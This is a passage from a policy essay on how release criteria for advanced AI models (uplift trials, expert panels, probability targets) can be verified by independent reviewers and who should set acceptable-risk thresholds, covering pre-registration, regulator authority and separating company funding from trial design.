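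None of the three forms has all these qualities. The trial is the easiest to verify, but its results go out of date quickly. The probability target is the easiest to justify because it limits the harm itself, but it is the hardest to verify. The panel can express uncertainty, but only that of its members.

The experts agreed on desirable qualities but not on how to justify a particular threshold, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool at all. The researchers acknowledge that they never asked about this directly and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

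### What reviewers need, and who should set the limit

For the trial, a reviewer needs the registered protocol, every participant's results, and a record of the model version and safeguards in use. Summary figures aren't enough. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the earlier coding only because they had the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models.

To check the safeguards, reviewers need permission to attack the released version with methods they choose, and prompt notice of any changes. To check the panel, they need each panelist's estimate and a list of everyone the company approached. To check the probability target, they need the whole risk model and the government's information about potential attackers.

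Reviewers also need to know about trials and panels that the company didn't publish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI institutes keep a secure register. Before data collection begins, researchers would record their plans there and independent experts would review the methods. If every release trial had to be on the register, a company couldn't quietly repeat a study until it passed.

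Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate group to decide how much risk is acceptable. The experts in the survey wanted several groups involved and opposed leaving the decision to companies alone or governments alone. These views are compatible if a regulator decides after consulting scientists, companies and the people who would bear the risk.

The same regulator would have to approve the technical details, because they can change how much risk the criterion allows. A company that proposes a margin of 15 percentage points may have chosen it because a trial with 73 people in each group can detect a rise that large, not because a smaller rise would be safe. In Amazon's study, the company's staff and outside specialists at Nemesys Insights wrote the decision rule, ran the trial and judged the results. Anthropic has revised its own thresholds. Such revisions can be well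 founded, but a company allowed to set and revise its own limit can always loosen it.

Companies could still help pay for the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders of Active Site's trial. The researchers consulted both funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. A regulator could require the same separation for release trials. Companies would contribute to a common fund, and an independent team would choose the tasks, participants and trial size.
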